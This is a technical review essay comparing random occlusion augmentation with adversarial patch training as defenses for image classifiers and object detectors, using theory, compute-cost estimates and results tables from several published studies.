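The signs of the weights also matter. If all 192 were negative, brighter pixels would always lower the score, so a plain white square would be the worst possible patch. Random occlusion with a white fill would then be adversarial training without the need to optimize a patch. With positive and negative weights mixed at random, the best single colour shifts the score by only about 10a. Image models respond to edges and textures, which need weights of both signs, so a uniform colour should usually be far from the worst content. The same reasoning suggests that random textures, in which neighbouring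 pixels vary together, could be harder than independent noise in each pixel.

The largest omission in the linear analysis is that neural networks aren't linear. A linear score can limit a region's influence only by shrinking its weights, which also discards real evidence there. A network can learn to cap the influence of any small area, or to discount content that looks unlike a natural photo. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent functions that resist attacks. Standard training doesn't push networks toward such functions, and random patches add little, because a network that already classifies randomly patched images correctly has nothing to correct.

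Because a network is nonlinear, the attack also needs many steps and may still miss the worst patch. The true ratio between optimized and random patches can therefore be smaller or larger than 24, and only an adaptive attack can measure it.

### Random sampling covers places but not contents

A patch's mask m has far fewer possible values than its content d. An 8 by 8 square fits into a 32 by 32 image at 25 × 25 = 625 positions, or 336 if it must stay clear of the central 10 by 10 pixels, as in the tests by Rao and colleagues. A training run with ten million patched images would use each of the 625 positions about 16,000 times. Any single image would be patched at only about 170 of them in 200 passes, but neighbouring positions overlap almost completely, so the model still gets a fair sample of every part of the picture.

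There are 256 to the power of 192, or about 10⁴⁶², possible patches. Even if every value were either 0 or 1, there would be about 6 × 10⁵⁷. In the linear example, the attacker has to get 192 signs right. A random patch gets about 96 of them right, give or take 7.

When a patch hurts a classifier by covering useful parts of the image, the damage depends only on where the patch sits. Random occlusion therefore works well against this effect, which is also why DeVries and Taylor found that random squares worked as well as squares aimed at the most active part of the image. An adversarial patch can also add misleading evidence, and the damage then depends on the patch's content as well as its position. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce a patch close to the worst case of this kind.

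Rao and colleagues point out that random placement also has limits, since it rarely exposes the model to the especially vulnerable positions. A computer can try all of a few hundred positions, but there are too many possible patch contents to do the same, so any method that trains against the worst content needs gradients.

### How much less damage random noise does

The linear example is a special case of a more general result. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared three kinds of noise. Worst-case noise is the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label. Random noise is a change in a random direction, made just large enough to change the label. What they call semi-random noise falls between the two, and is the smallest label-changing change an attacker can find within a limited set of randomly chosen directions.

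Let n be the number of values in the image, k the number of directions open to the attacker, and r the length of the shortest route when every direction is open. For a linear classifier, the shortest route within k random directions has a length of about

r × √(n/k)

With only one random direction, k = 1 and the noise has to be √n times as long as the worst-case change. On a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and this factor is about 55. An attacker with an 8 by 8 patch controls 192 values, a sixteenth of the total, so k = 192 and the change has to be only √(3,072/192) = 4 times as long as the worst-case change.

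For networks, the formula assumes that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. With a sixteenth of the directions, the proof assumes that the boundary curves no more tightly than a sphere whose radius is about 80 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues did not check this condition directly, but they tested the formula on four networks with up to a hundred times fewer directions than values. The measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction on average. For a CIFAR-10 network with a sixteenth of the directions, the same share as in the patch example, they were 2% above it.

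The theory covers random sets of directions, but a patch is a fixed block of neighbouring pixels, and a network may be more or less sensitive to such a block than to a random set. One demonstration suggests that the result can also hold for some structured sets. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written across the image in different places and sizes, and still found a change that was too faint to see but turned the label into "pineapple".

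### Training with noise as a penalty on gradients

The results so far describe a trained model. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed how weak noise affects a model during training. The derivation uses a model with one output f(x), a target t and a squared error, and adds independent noise with mean zero and variance η² to every input value. It has three steps.

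1. Approximate f at the noisy input by its value at the clean input, plus the gradient times the noise, plus a term with second derivatives.
2. Average the squared error over the noise. Everything proportional to the noise itself vanishes, because positive and negative noise cancel.
3. Two terms proportional to η² remain. One contains the squared gradient. The other contains the gap between f and its target, and it drops out at the minimum, where the gap averages to almost zero.

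The result is

average error with noise ≈ error without noise + (η²/2) × Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Training with weak noise is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the squares of the gradients. The model learns to react less to each value, which usually helps it on new images.

A worst-case attacker who can change every value by ε can shift the output by about ε × Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ|, or ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form exactly for logistic regression. A patch attacker can exploit many small gradients because they add up in this sum, whereas they contribute little to the sum of squares that applies to random changes.

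Bishop's version for classification losses has a further factor, which is p(1 − p) for the logistic model in the worked example, where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 98.2%, the penalty is 0.0014, nearly the whole difference between the losses of the grey and the random patch. At p = 99.9%, it would be about 18 times smaller. Training on noise therefore has little effect once the model is confident, while the optimized patch in the example keeps producing a high loss until the model resists it.

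Bishop's formula assumes weak noise, which holds only for the faintest squares in Patch Gaussian. Random Erasing replaces pixels completely, so higher-order terms matter, and it hides evidence as well as adding noise. For Random Erasing, the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect, but the size may be quite different from what it predicts.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, describe noise as blurring the function that the model tries to learn. They note as a drawback that the model has to see many more examples to average over the noise.

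### The case for a link between noise and attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that random and adversarial errors are two signs of the same weakness, and that a model that makes mistakes on noisy images must also have adversarial examples.

Their argument starts from a linear model and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance of

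z × σ

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share μ in one tail of the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then only 0.23 away from the image, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues found that networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this relationship. They also used a theorem about the bell curve that holds for any model, however its errors are arranged: at least half of the noisy images lie within z × σ of an error.

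A model therefore can't be robust to small attacks unless it makes almost no errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

This seems to contradict the MNIST experiment, in which noise gave no real protection. The size of the noise probably explains much of the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise with the same limit per pixel as the attack. Ford and colleagues drew σ from values up to 0.4 in training, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack changes each value by about 0.03. Noise that large moves the image as far in the worst direction as the attacker can, even though only a small part of it lies along that direction.

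Random patch content can't be made larger than the attack to compensate, because the attacker may already use the full range from black to white. In the linear example, the effect of the highest-variance random patch, with every value either black or white, has a standard deviation of 6.9a. The attacker's 96a is still 14 standard deviations away.

The formula from Ford and colleagues gives the error rate on random patches that robustness to patches would require. Random values in a patch have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the best patch is 6.9 away from a grey one, so z, the distance in standard deviations, has to be 24. The matching error rate is around one in 10¹²⁷. A model that made no mistakes on ten million random patches would have demonstrated a z of about 5. Errors on random and optimized patches are linked in this example, as Ford and colleagues claim, but the link gives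 almost no information about safety at that distance.

Ford and colleagues also searched for errors only up to a distance of 1 from the image, while an 8 by 8 patch can move a CIFAR-10 image by at least 7. For one image, they found an error at a distance of 0.159. By the rule from Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker confined to 192 random directions would need about 0.64, less than a tenth of the distance that the patch allows. This gap suggests that halving a model's sensitivity, or even dividing it by five, may not be enough to stop a patch attack. Ford and colleagues report an exception on MNIST, where an adversarially trained model resisted small attacks without getting better on noise. They attribute this to the model being far from linear.

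Patch Gaussian partly gets around the limit on pixel values by adding noise over a larger area, a square of 25 by 25 pixels. In the linear example, at the highest noise level and with the square fully inside the image, the false evidence has a standard deviation of about 19a, compared with 4a for an 8 by 8 patch of random values. The attacker's 96a is only about 5 of these larger standard deviations away. On this rough estimate, Patch Gaussian should prepare a model for false evidence better than small random squares do, though most of its training images have weaker noise.

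The argument by Ford and colleagues can still be used to rule out a defense. They found that several published defenses, which had only made gradients hard to compute, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. The reasoning is even simpler for patches. An attacker can use random content, so a model that fails on random-noise patches will also fail on optimized ones, and checking this takes almost no compute.

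### The cost of the inner maximum

Random occlusion would have little appeal if optimized patches were cheap. The cost of an ordinary training step is one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each step of the patch attack needs the same two passes. If the trainer runs T attack steps on a share r of the images, training costs about

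1 + r × T

times as much as normal. With the settings that Rao and colleagues used, T = 25 and r = 0.5, this is 13.5. A run that would take one hour takes 13 and a half. Random occlusion has T = 0 and costs about 1.

Searching for a more damaging patch location adds forward passes but no backward passes. Rao and colleagues try either one random direction per step, which takes one extra forward pass, or all four directions, which takes four. The table assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb.

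| Training | Attack steps T | Share of images r | Cost relative to normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random occlusion | 0 | any | about 1 |
| One-step patches | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ten-step patches | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 25-step patches, random place | 25 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 25-step patches, one direction tried per step | 25 | 0.5 | about 18 |
| 25-step patches, four directions tried per step | 25 | 0.5 | about 30 |
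| 25-step patches on every image | 25 | 1 | 26 |

Restarts multiply T, so three restarts on half of the images would bring the cost of 25-step patches to 38.5.

The formula gives two ways to reduce computation, using fewer optimization steps or patching fewer images, and both have drawbacks. Fewer steps produce weaker patches, and a model can learn to resist those without resisting stronger ones. Skipping the location search may be a better option. When Rao and colleagues allowed each method the same number of forward passes, patches at random locations produced the most robust CIFAR-10 model, although on traffic signs a location search that needs little computation did better.

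A developer could also use optimized patches only at the end of training. Using them for the last tenth of the run would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 13.5, or about 2.3 times the normal compute. This calculation doesn't show how much robustness such a short phase would give.

The figure of 1 for random occlusion slightly understates its total training compute because it measures compute per pass over the data. Models trained with random squares often need more passes, as Reed and colleagues would predict and Yun and colleagues found with Cutout. But even three times as many passes would raise the figure only to 3, less than a quarter of the 13.5.

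## Experiments in which the patch is optimized against the occlusion-trained model

Rao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, in six ways and then optimized new patches against each model. One of the six was trained with random-noise patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the same size as the attacker's patch.

The attack was strong, with 30 restarts of 100 iterations and 3 restarts of 1,000 iterations for each test image. An image counted as an error if any of the 33 patches fooled the model. The test images were 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 1,273 from the 43-class German traffic sign set. The table gives the robust error for a patch that always sits three pixels from the top and left edges, and for a patch at a random location that the attacker does not adjust. In the last two rows, training also moved each patch toward more damaging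 locations, trying one direction or all four after every step.

| Training | CIFAR-10, fixed place | CIFAR-10, random place | Traffic signs, fixed place | Traffic signs, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 95.4% |
| Random-noise patches | 94.5% | 99.7% | 6.7% | 69.2% |
| Optimized patches, one fixed place | 63.4% | 82.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% |
| Optimized patches, random places | 51.0% | 60.9% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
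| Optimized patches, one direction tried | 40.4% | 54.2% | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| Optimized patches, four directions tried | 27.9% | 39.6% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-10, training on random noise gave almost no protection. Against patches at random places, the model trained on noise got three of the 1,000 images right and the ordinary model got none. When the attacker also searched for a good location, the noise-trained model got one right. Training on optimized patches at random places brought the robust error down to 60.9%, and training with the full location search brought it down to 39.6%.

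Rao and colleagues also mapped where the patch ended up over 1,000 short runs of the attack. A patch at nearly every permitted location could cause an error in the ordinary model and the random-noise model. After adversarial patch training, the attack worked only at a few specific locations, and none of the 1,000 runs succeeded against the model trained with the full location search. The random-noise model was trained with patches all over the image, so untrained locations can't explain its failure. Its training never included adversarial patch content, which is the weakness one would expect from training on the average patch instead of the worst one.

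Rao and colleagues do not report the random-noise model's robust error against universal patches. The model trained with the full location search had a robust error of only 9.1% against these patches, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary model. Random noise might do better against this weaker kind of patch, but the reported results don't show whether it does.

They also tested only one form of random occlusion. Cutout's usual 16 by 16 square and the very large squares of Patch Gaussian might give different results.

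### Why traffic signs show a real gain

On traffic signs, random noise lowered the robust error at random places by 26 points, nearly a third of the 84-point reduction from optimized patches at random places. It also gave the lowest clean error of the six models, at 2.0%, compared with 2.7% for ordinary training and 2.1% to 2.7% for the models trained on optimized patches. That difference in clean error is about nine images and may be chance, but the 26-point reduction is not.

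The results for the fixed location suggest an explanation. A patch near the top left corner fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on almost every image, but it fooled the ordinary sign model on only 12.5%. A traffic sign usually fills the middle of its picture, so the corners show background and are of little use for classification. A patch at a random location often covers part of the sign, and the error rises to 95.4%. Damage on traffic signs therefore depends heavily on the patch's location, and random occlusion samples locations well.

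Signs may also be easier to recognize from a part, because every stop sign has the same shape, colours and lettering, while two photos of dogs can have little in common. A network that has seen each part of a sign covered during training can learn to use the rest. Testing the models on patches with random content would be an easy way to check this explanation, since almost all the errors would then come from the patch covering part of the image, but Rao and colleagues don't report that test.

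The content of the training patches still matters a great deal on signs. With patches at random places in both cases, training on optimized instead of random content lowered the robust error from 69.2% to 11.3%. When the attacker searched for the best location, the model trained on random noise failed on 79.9% of signs, which is better than the ordinary model's 98.8% but still too high for a working defense.

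Oddly, the model in the table that trained on optimized patches at one fixed place had a robust error of 85.6% on signs when patches were placed at random, worse than the model trained on random noise everywhere. Rao and colleagues take this as a hint that location may matter more than content. But on CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, with 82.1% for optimized patches at one place and 99.7% for random noise everywhere.

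Both results make sense if a training patch has to be harmful before a model learns much from it. On CIFAR-10, patches at the fixed location were effective, so the model trained on hard examples and some of what it learned carried over to other locations. On signs, even an optimized patch at the fixed location rarely caused an error. The model therefore trained mostly on easy examples, with the patch in a corner it hardly used, and never saw a patch on the sign itself, which random noise sometimes covered.

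### Robustness for a given amount of compute

Rao and colleagues also compared methods at an equal 50 forward passes per attacked image, which allowed 50 optimization steps for randomly placed patches but only 10 with the full location search. The next table combines these models with the earlier ones and ranks them by estimated training compute, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. The robust errors are for the attack that searches in all four directions.

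| Training patches | Optimization steps | Cost relative to normal training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, random places | 0 | about 1 | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Optimized, four directions tried | 10 | about 13 | 56.5% | 23.2% |
| Optimized, random places | 25 | 13.5 | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimized, one direction tried | 25 | about 18 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Optimized, random places | 50 | 26 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
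| Optimized, four directions tried | 25 | about 30 | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model used 50 steps at random places. Its robust error was 35.7%, compared with 45.1% for the model with the full location search, which took slightly more compute to train. Increasing the number of steps from 25 to 50 nearly halved the error.

The model trained with 50 steps used as many forward passes as the model trained with 10 steps and a full location search, but it needed 50 backward passes for each attacked image instead of 10, so its training took about twice as much compute. Among the models that took about 13 times as much compute as normal training, the one with the full location search had lower error on CIFAR-10 but higher error on traffic signs. Rao and colleagues trained one model for each setting, so chance differences between training runs may account for a few points, which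 could explain why 50 steps did slightly worse than 25 on signs.

Switching from random noise to the optimized patches that needed the least compute cut the robust error by 43 points on CIFAR-10 and by 57 on signs. Rao and colleagues tested nothing between 1 and 13 times the normal compute, so a developer with three times the normal compute available would have to run that experiment.

Besides random noise, they tested another defense that takes little compute. It keeps only the strongest frequencies of every image, in training and at test time. Under the attack with the four-way search, the better version of this filter had a robust error of 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.6% on signs, so on signs it was no better than random noise.

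### How a short attack flatters random occlusion

The next table shows how the robust error on CIFAR-10 grew with the strength of the attack, so a less careful test would have led to a very different conclusion. The patches are placed at random locations, and the attack has 3 restarts in every row except the last.

| Iterations | Ordinary training | Random-noise patches | Optimized patches, random places |
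|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% | 16.4% |
| 25 | 98.9% | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 86.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 37.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| 100, with 30 restarts | 100.0% | 99.4% | 33.0% |

With 10 attack iterations, random noise seems to protect the model on 42 of every 100 images. That advantage falls to 2.5 points at 1,000 iterations and to 0.6 points with more restarts. A paper that stopped at 10 iterations could accurately report that random occlusion, with little added computation, nearly halves the robust error against that attack.

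The attack's starting point probably explains much of this. The attack begins with uniformly random values in the patch, which the random-noise model saw in training. The model handles such patches well, so the attack has to change the patch more before it does harm, which takes more steps than a short attack has.

The weak attack also makes adversarial patch training look more robust than it is. The model's robust error more than triples between 10 and 1,000 attack iterations. It hardly changes from 10 to 50 iterations, so a tester could easily conclude that the attack had converged, but the error then rises by about 40 points. Under the strongest attack, this model still does much better than the ordinary one, unlike the random-noise model.

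Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, found that an attack's starting point can matter as much as its number of steps. They tested universal patches covering about 14% of the image on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photos. One existing defense keeps a single patch throughout training and strengthens it by one gradient step per batch. A model trained this way classified 41% of images correctly against attacks that started from random values, but only 9% against attacks that started from a piece of a real photo.

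Their own method keeps a collection of 1,000 patches, each aimed at a particular class, and updates them throughout training. When these patches started as pieces of training photos, the model's accuracy was 59% without an attack and 53% under the strongest of four attacks. When they started as random values, accuracy was 56% against attacks that also started from random values, but only 23% under the strongest of the four. Training with patches that start as noise can evidently leave a model vulnerable to patches that look like parts of photos. Random-noise occlusion uses only noise, so tests of it should include attacks that start from real image content.

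The attack by Rao and colleagues uses 6,000 optimization steps per image without the location search, or 6 million for 1,000 images. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes takes 10 million comparable steps. Testing one model thoroughly therefore takes a little over half as much compute as training it, which is feasible even for a developer who chose random occlusion to save compute.

### Rectangles at the worst place

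Wu and colleagues do not provide a second comparison because they did not train a model on random occlusion. They compared their method, which trains on optimized rectangles, with ordinary training, adversarial training against small changes to the whole image, and randomized smoothing.

Randomized smoothing is the nearest of these to random occlusion. It adds Gaussian noise to whole images in training, and at test time the model classifies many noisy copies of each image (1,000 in Wu and colleagues' tests) and takes the most common answer. Wu and colleagues' results resemble the split that Rao and colleagues found. Against stop sign stickers optimized for 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 25% for the ordinary model, 62.5% with smoothing and 90.5% with training on optimized rectangles. On faces with optimized eyeglass frames, smoothing left accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.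 The stop sign test had only 40 images, though, and smoothing gave such inconsistent results there that Wu and colleagues averaged five runs.

The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and about 5% of a traffic sign image. Wu and colleagues then attacked the models with patches of various sizes, which, like the toaster sticker, were designed to make the models predict a target class. The table gives accuracy on faces of ten people. The smoothing column uses the noise level that did best at medium patch sizes, and the last column is for training with rectangles of 70 by 70 pixels.

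| Share of the image covered | Ordinary training | Randomized smoothing | Optimized rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 33.9% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 26.6% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% |

The model trained on rectangles stayed accurate against patches up to one and a half times the size of its training rectangles, but was much less accurate against larger ones. Training on optimized patches also has limits, and a developer has to decide in advance how large a patch to expect.

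Training on adversarially placed patches can lower clean accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' traffic sign experiments, accuracy on unattacked images was 98.7% for the ordinary model and 92.5% or 95.8% for models trained on 7 by 7 rectangles, depending on how thoroughly the training searched for the most damaging position. Rao and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because they kept their patches off the centre of the image, while Wu and colleagues allowed the rectangle to go anywhere, including over the number on a speed limit sign.

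Searching for the worst place to put the rectangle took the most computation. Trying a grey rectangle at every fifth pixel of a 224 by 224 face image takes about 2,000 forward passes, equivalent to about 670 ordinary training steps. Wu and colleagues reduced this by using the gradient to pick 30 promising places and testing only those. They also trained for only five passes over the data, starting from a model that had already learned the task. If every image carried a rectangle optimized for 50 steps, those five passes would take about 11 times the computation of the ordinary 30 passes with the gradient method, and about 120 times without it.

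Wu and colleagues do not report results for training on the grey rectangles from their location search without optimizing any content. This would amount to Cutout at the worst location instead of a random one, and it would show how much of the benefit comes from the location and how much from the content. With the gradient shortcut, it would also take far less compute than optimizing the content too.

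### Object detectors

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, attacked the object detector YOLOv5 on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photos. They trained one version normally and another with augmentation meant to make it robust to common occlusions. The augmentation multiplied pixel values, applied geometric changes such as shifts and rotations, and replaced dropped pixels with Gaussian noise. Only part of it is therefore random occlusion, and the dropped pixels may have been scattered rather than connected.

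They optimized 25 new patches against each version of the detector to stop it from finding objects. These patches succeeded 60.0% of the time against the plain model and 59.3% against the augmented one.

Even the small difference in success rate may have nothing to do with patches. Lee and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the share of real objects that the detector finds, which seems to include objects it would have missed anyway. Without any patch, the plain model found 59.6% of the objects and the augmented model 60.3%, a gap of 0.7 percentage points, which is the same as the gap in success rate. Better detection on clean images could therefore account for all of the augmented model's apparent robustness, although its average precision at the usual overlap threshold was lower, at 60.3 compared with 65.8.

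The same definition makes the patches look stronger than they are. The plain model misses about 40% of objects even without a patch. In a later test, it missed 52.5% with random-noise patches and 62.1% with optimized ones, so optimizing the patch added about ten percentage points. The paper reports that the patches covered 25% to 30% of the image, so occlusion alone was bound to account for much of the effect.

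Lee and colleagues then tried training on optimized patches. Each patch took about four and a half hours to produce on one graphics card, so they could not make new ones for every batch. Instead, they prepared 50 in advance, pasted each into 2,345 training photos, and mixed these with an equal number of unpatched photos. The success rate of these patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but new patches optimized against the newly trained model succeeded 58.8% of the time.

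The model had mostly learned to recognize 50 particular patches. The remaining gain of 3.3 points is small, and about a third of it could come from a slightly higher detection rate on clean images. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement in the model's inherent robustness, which is hard to reconcile with their numbers.

The retrained model had a mean average precision of 75.5 on images with the familiar patches but only 46.8 on images without any. This is puzzling, because a patch that covers a quarter of an image should not make objects easier to find. The test images may have overlapped with the training images, or the model may have learned to treat a familiar patch as a clue. Either would mean that the fall to 16.2% exaggerates the benefit even against familiar patches.

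A detector can resist adversarial patches better when the training patches change along with the model. Metzen and colleagues tested a traffic light detector with universal patches that were optimized against it and covered less than half a percent of the image. With ordinary training, the detector's mean average precision fell from 41 to 9 under attack. When they trained it with a collection of patches that they kept updating, it fell only from 41 to 38. They did not train a detector on random patches.

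The most favourable results for random patches come from infrared images. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 to find people in thermal images. They pasted patches of random size, angle and position into the training images, and filled each patch with black, uniform noise or the inverted colours of the image underneath. In some versions they also gave the patches their own label, so the detector learned to find patches as well as people. For comparison, they trained detectors on patches that were optimized during training and placed in the same random way.

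| Training | No patch | Random noise | Freely optimized patch | Heated and cooled pads | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 64.4 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 1 |
| Random patches | 91.9 | 84.1 | 50.9 | 65.8 | 1 |
| Random patches with their own label | 93.6 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 1 |
| Optimized patches | 92.6 | 87.4 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Optimized patches with their own label | 94.0 | 81.6 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 5 |

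Training on random patches alone did much better than ordinary training, but against the freely optimized patch its average precision was 30 points lower than that of training on optimized patches. Once the detector also had to locate the patches, training on random patches came within about two points of the best result in a fifth of the training time. The extra label adds almost no overhead, and a developer who already uses random occlusion on a detector could easily add it.

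The content of the random patches also mattered. With the patch label in place, average precision against the freely optimized patch was 41.1 after training only on black patches, 77.5 after training only on noise, and 78.0 after training only on inverted colours. This fits the idea that training on plain squares helps a model handle hidden evidence but not false evidence.

Strack and colleagues do not make clear whether they optimized a new patch against each defended detector or reused patches made for the ordinary one. If they reused them, the table covers only transferred patches. The comparison with training on optimized patches was also weak, because they generated a new patch only every 15 passes in a run of 50, or three or four in all. They suspect that the detector overfitted to this small set. The test set contained only 84 images with 154 people.

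Random occlusion is also unusually well suited to infrared. The patch of heated and cooled pads has nine cells, each either hot or cold, so there are only 512 possible patterns. Training can sample all of them at many positions, which is impossible for a colour patch with 192 freely chosen values. Strack and colleagues found that the pads did only slightly more damage than random noise to the detectors trained on patches, and concluded that the remaining errors came mostly from hiding the person's body. Random occlusion is much more likely to work where a camera or printing method restricts what a patch can look like.

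### ImageNet and vision transformers

Comparisons on larger images and newer networks are scarce, and those that exist leave out one of the two training methods or use a restricted attack. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) compared DeiT-S, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size and clean accuracy. The attack places up to four patches, made from a fixed dictionary of textures, over at most 10% of an ImageNet photo. Under this attack, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 had 19.7%.

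Bai and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the training recipe, since they had trained only the transformer with strong augmentation. They retrained ResNet-50 with each part of that recipe. CutMix alone raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and CutMix with a set of random image distortions raised it to 52.4%, higher than the transformer's. Mixup gave only 31.5%, and adding it to CutMix lowered the result to 39.8%. The gain therefore seems to depend on pasting in a distinct region, which Mixup does not do because it blends whole images.

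This is the largest gain from low-compute augmentation against patches chosen for the model under attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.9% to 77.2%. But CutMix trains a model on images with pieces of real photos pasted in, and the attack pastes in real textures, so the test resembles the training. An attacker who can set every pixel freely has many more options. With ten patches instead of four, accuracy fell to 34.5% for the best ResNet-50 and about 29% for the transformer.

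The same study gives a reason for caution. When Bai and colleagues attacked both original models with small optimized changes to every pixel, up to 4/255, both had 0% accuracy, including the transformer trained with CutMix. They did not train any model on optimized patches, because they considered the results against the texture attack good enough without it, so the gain from CutMix can't be compared with the gain from such training. They also left Random Erasing out of the transformer's recipe, although the standard version includes it.

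A more recent study, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), instead tests Cutout on a vision transformer trained to detect whether an image contains a patch. After training on one patch, the version with Cutout was right 83% of the time on patches it had not seen, and 81% when the images were also noisy. A version trained with strong random distortions scored 86% and 78%. Adding random noise during training did not improve results on unseen patches. The patches were not optimized against the classifier, so an attacker who knew about it could probably fool it more often.

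## Tests with patches made for another model, including printed ones

On CIFAR-10, training on random noise failed against an attacker who had the model's weights, but most attackers don't have them. The operator of a traffic camera has no reason to publish the camera's detector, and a stranger usually can't test hundreds of images on it. Pintor and colleagues consider this the most likely situation in practice. The attacker must then use a transferred patch, which is made for a similar model that anyone can download.

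Patches often work against models they weren't made for. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, patches made for YOLO detectors also disrupted Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, and patches made for Faster R-CNN disrupted YOLO detectors. An attacker can make this more likely by optimizing one patch against several models at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimized against two detectors substantially reduced performance on detectors and datasets not used in the optimization.

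### What a transferred patch can show

When a transferred patch fools a model, the model has a weakness that an outsider can exploit. When the patch fails, the model may resist misleading content, or it may just differ from the model that the patch was made for.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, which Pintor and colleagues optimized against three convolutional networks, reduced the accuracy of VGG16, another convolutional network, from 78.3% to 46.5%. Two vision transformers lost much less accuracy, with ViT-B/16 falling from 85.1% to 82.7% and Swin-Tiny from 85.7% to 83.7%. Transformers can still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. When Bai and colleagues chose textures specifically against the transformer DeiT-S, its accuracy fell to 47.7%. Their attack could also cover more of the image, so the two tests are not strictly comparable, but the attacker's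 knowledge of the model probably matters a great deal.

Training with random occlusion changes the model, as any extra training does. A patch made on the earlier model may therefore lose some of its effect even if the new model is no harder to attack directly. A useful test needs a control model that had a similar amount of extra training without occlusion, and an adaptive attack alongside the transferred one. Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on 50 fixed patches, and it resisted those patches but failed against new ones.

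### Random patches on cars seen from above

Wang and colleagues ran a test with both. In their street-camera scenario, a driver puts a patch on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector. They tested on 63 images from the same camera as the 780 training images, so the training and test images show the same street.

The street, the detector and the attack largely follow *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). The detector is YOLOv3, pretrained to detect cars on a large collection of overhead images. Wang and colleagues call this pretrained model undefended, and they fine-tuned copies of it on the street images in different ways.

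The transferred patch is optimized against the undefended detector. The attacker has the same 780 training images as the defender but knows nothing about the defense. For the adaptive patch, the attacker also has the fine-tuned weights and knows the defense. Both patches are universal and optimized to work when printed. Transfer is easier here than between unrelated networks because every defended detector began as a copy of the one the attacker used.

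The full defense, ARMOR, combines random-noise patches on the cars in all training images with black backgrounds outside the labelled boxes. Training has three phases:

1. Fine-tune on the normal street images.
2. Fine-tune on images with black backgrounds, so that the detector learns from the cars and not from their surroundings.
3. Fine-tune on a mixture of normal images and images with black backgrounds.

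The last phase fixes a problem that the second phase creates. If everything except the cars is black, a detector can learn that anything not black is a car and will then detect cars all over a normal street.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives the average confidence on real cars and the average precision, each without a patch, with the transferred patch and with the adaptive patch.

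| Training on the street images | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transferred | Confidence, adaptive | Precision, no patch | Precision, transferred | Precision, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
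| Weather, random patches, black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Weather, random patches, mixed phase | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of them (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

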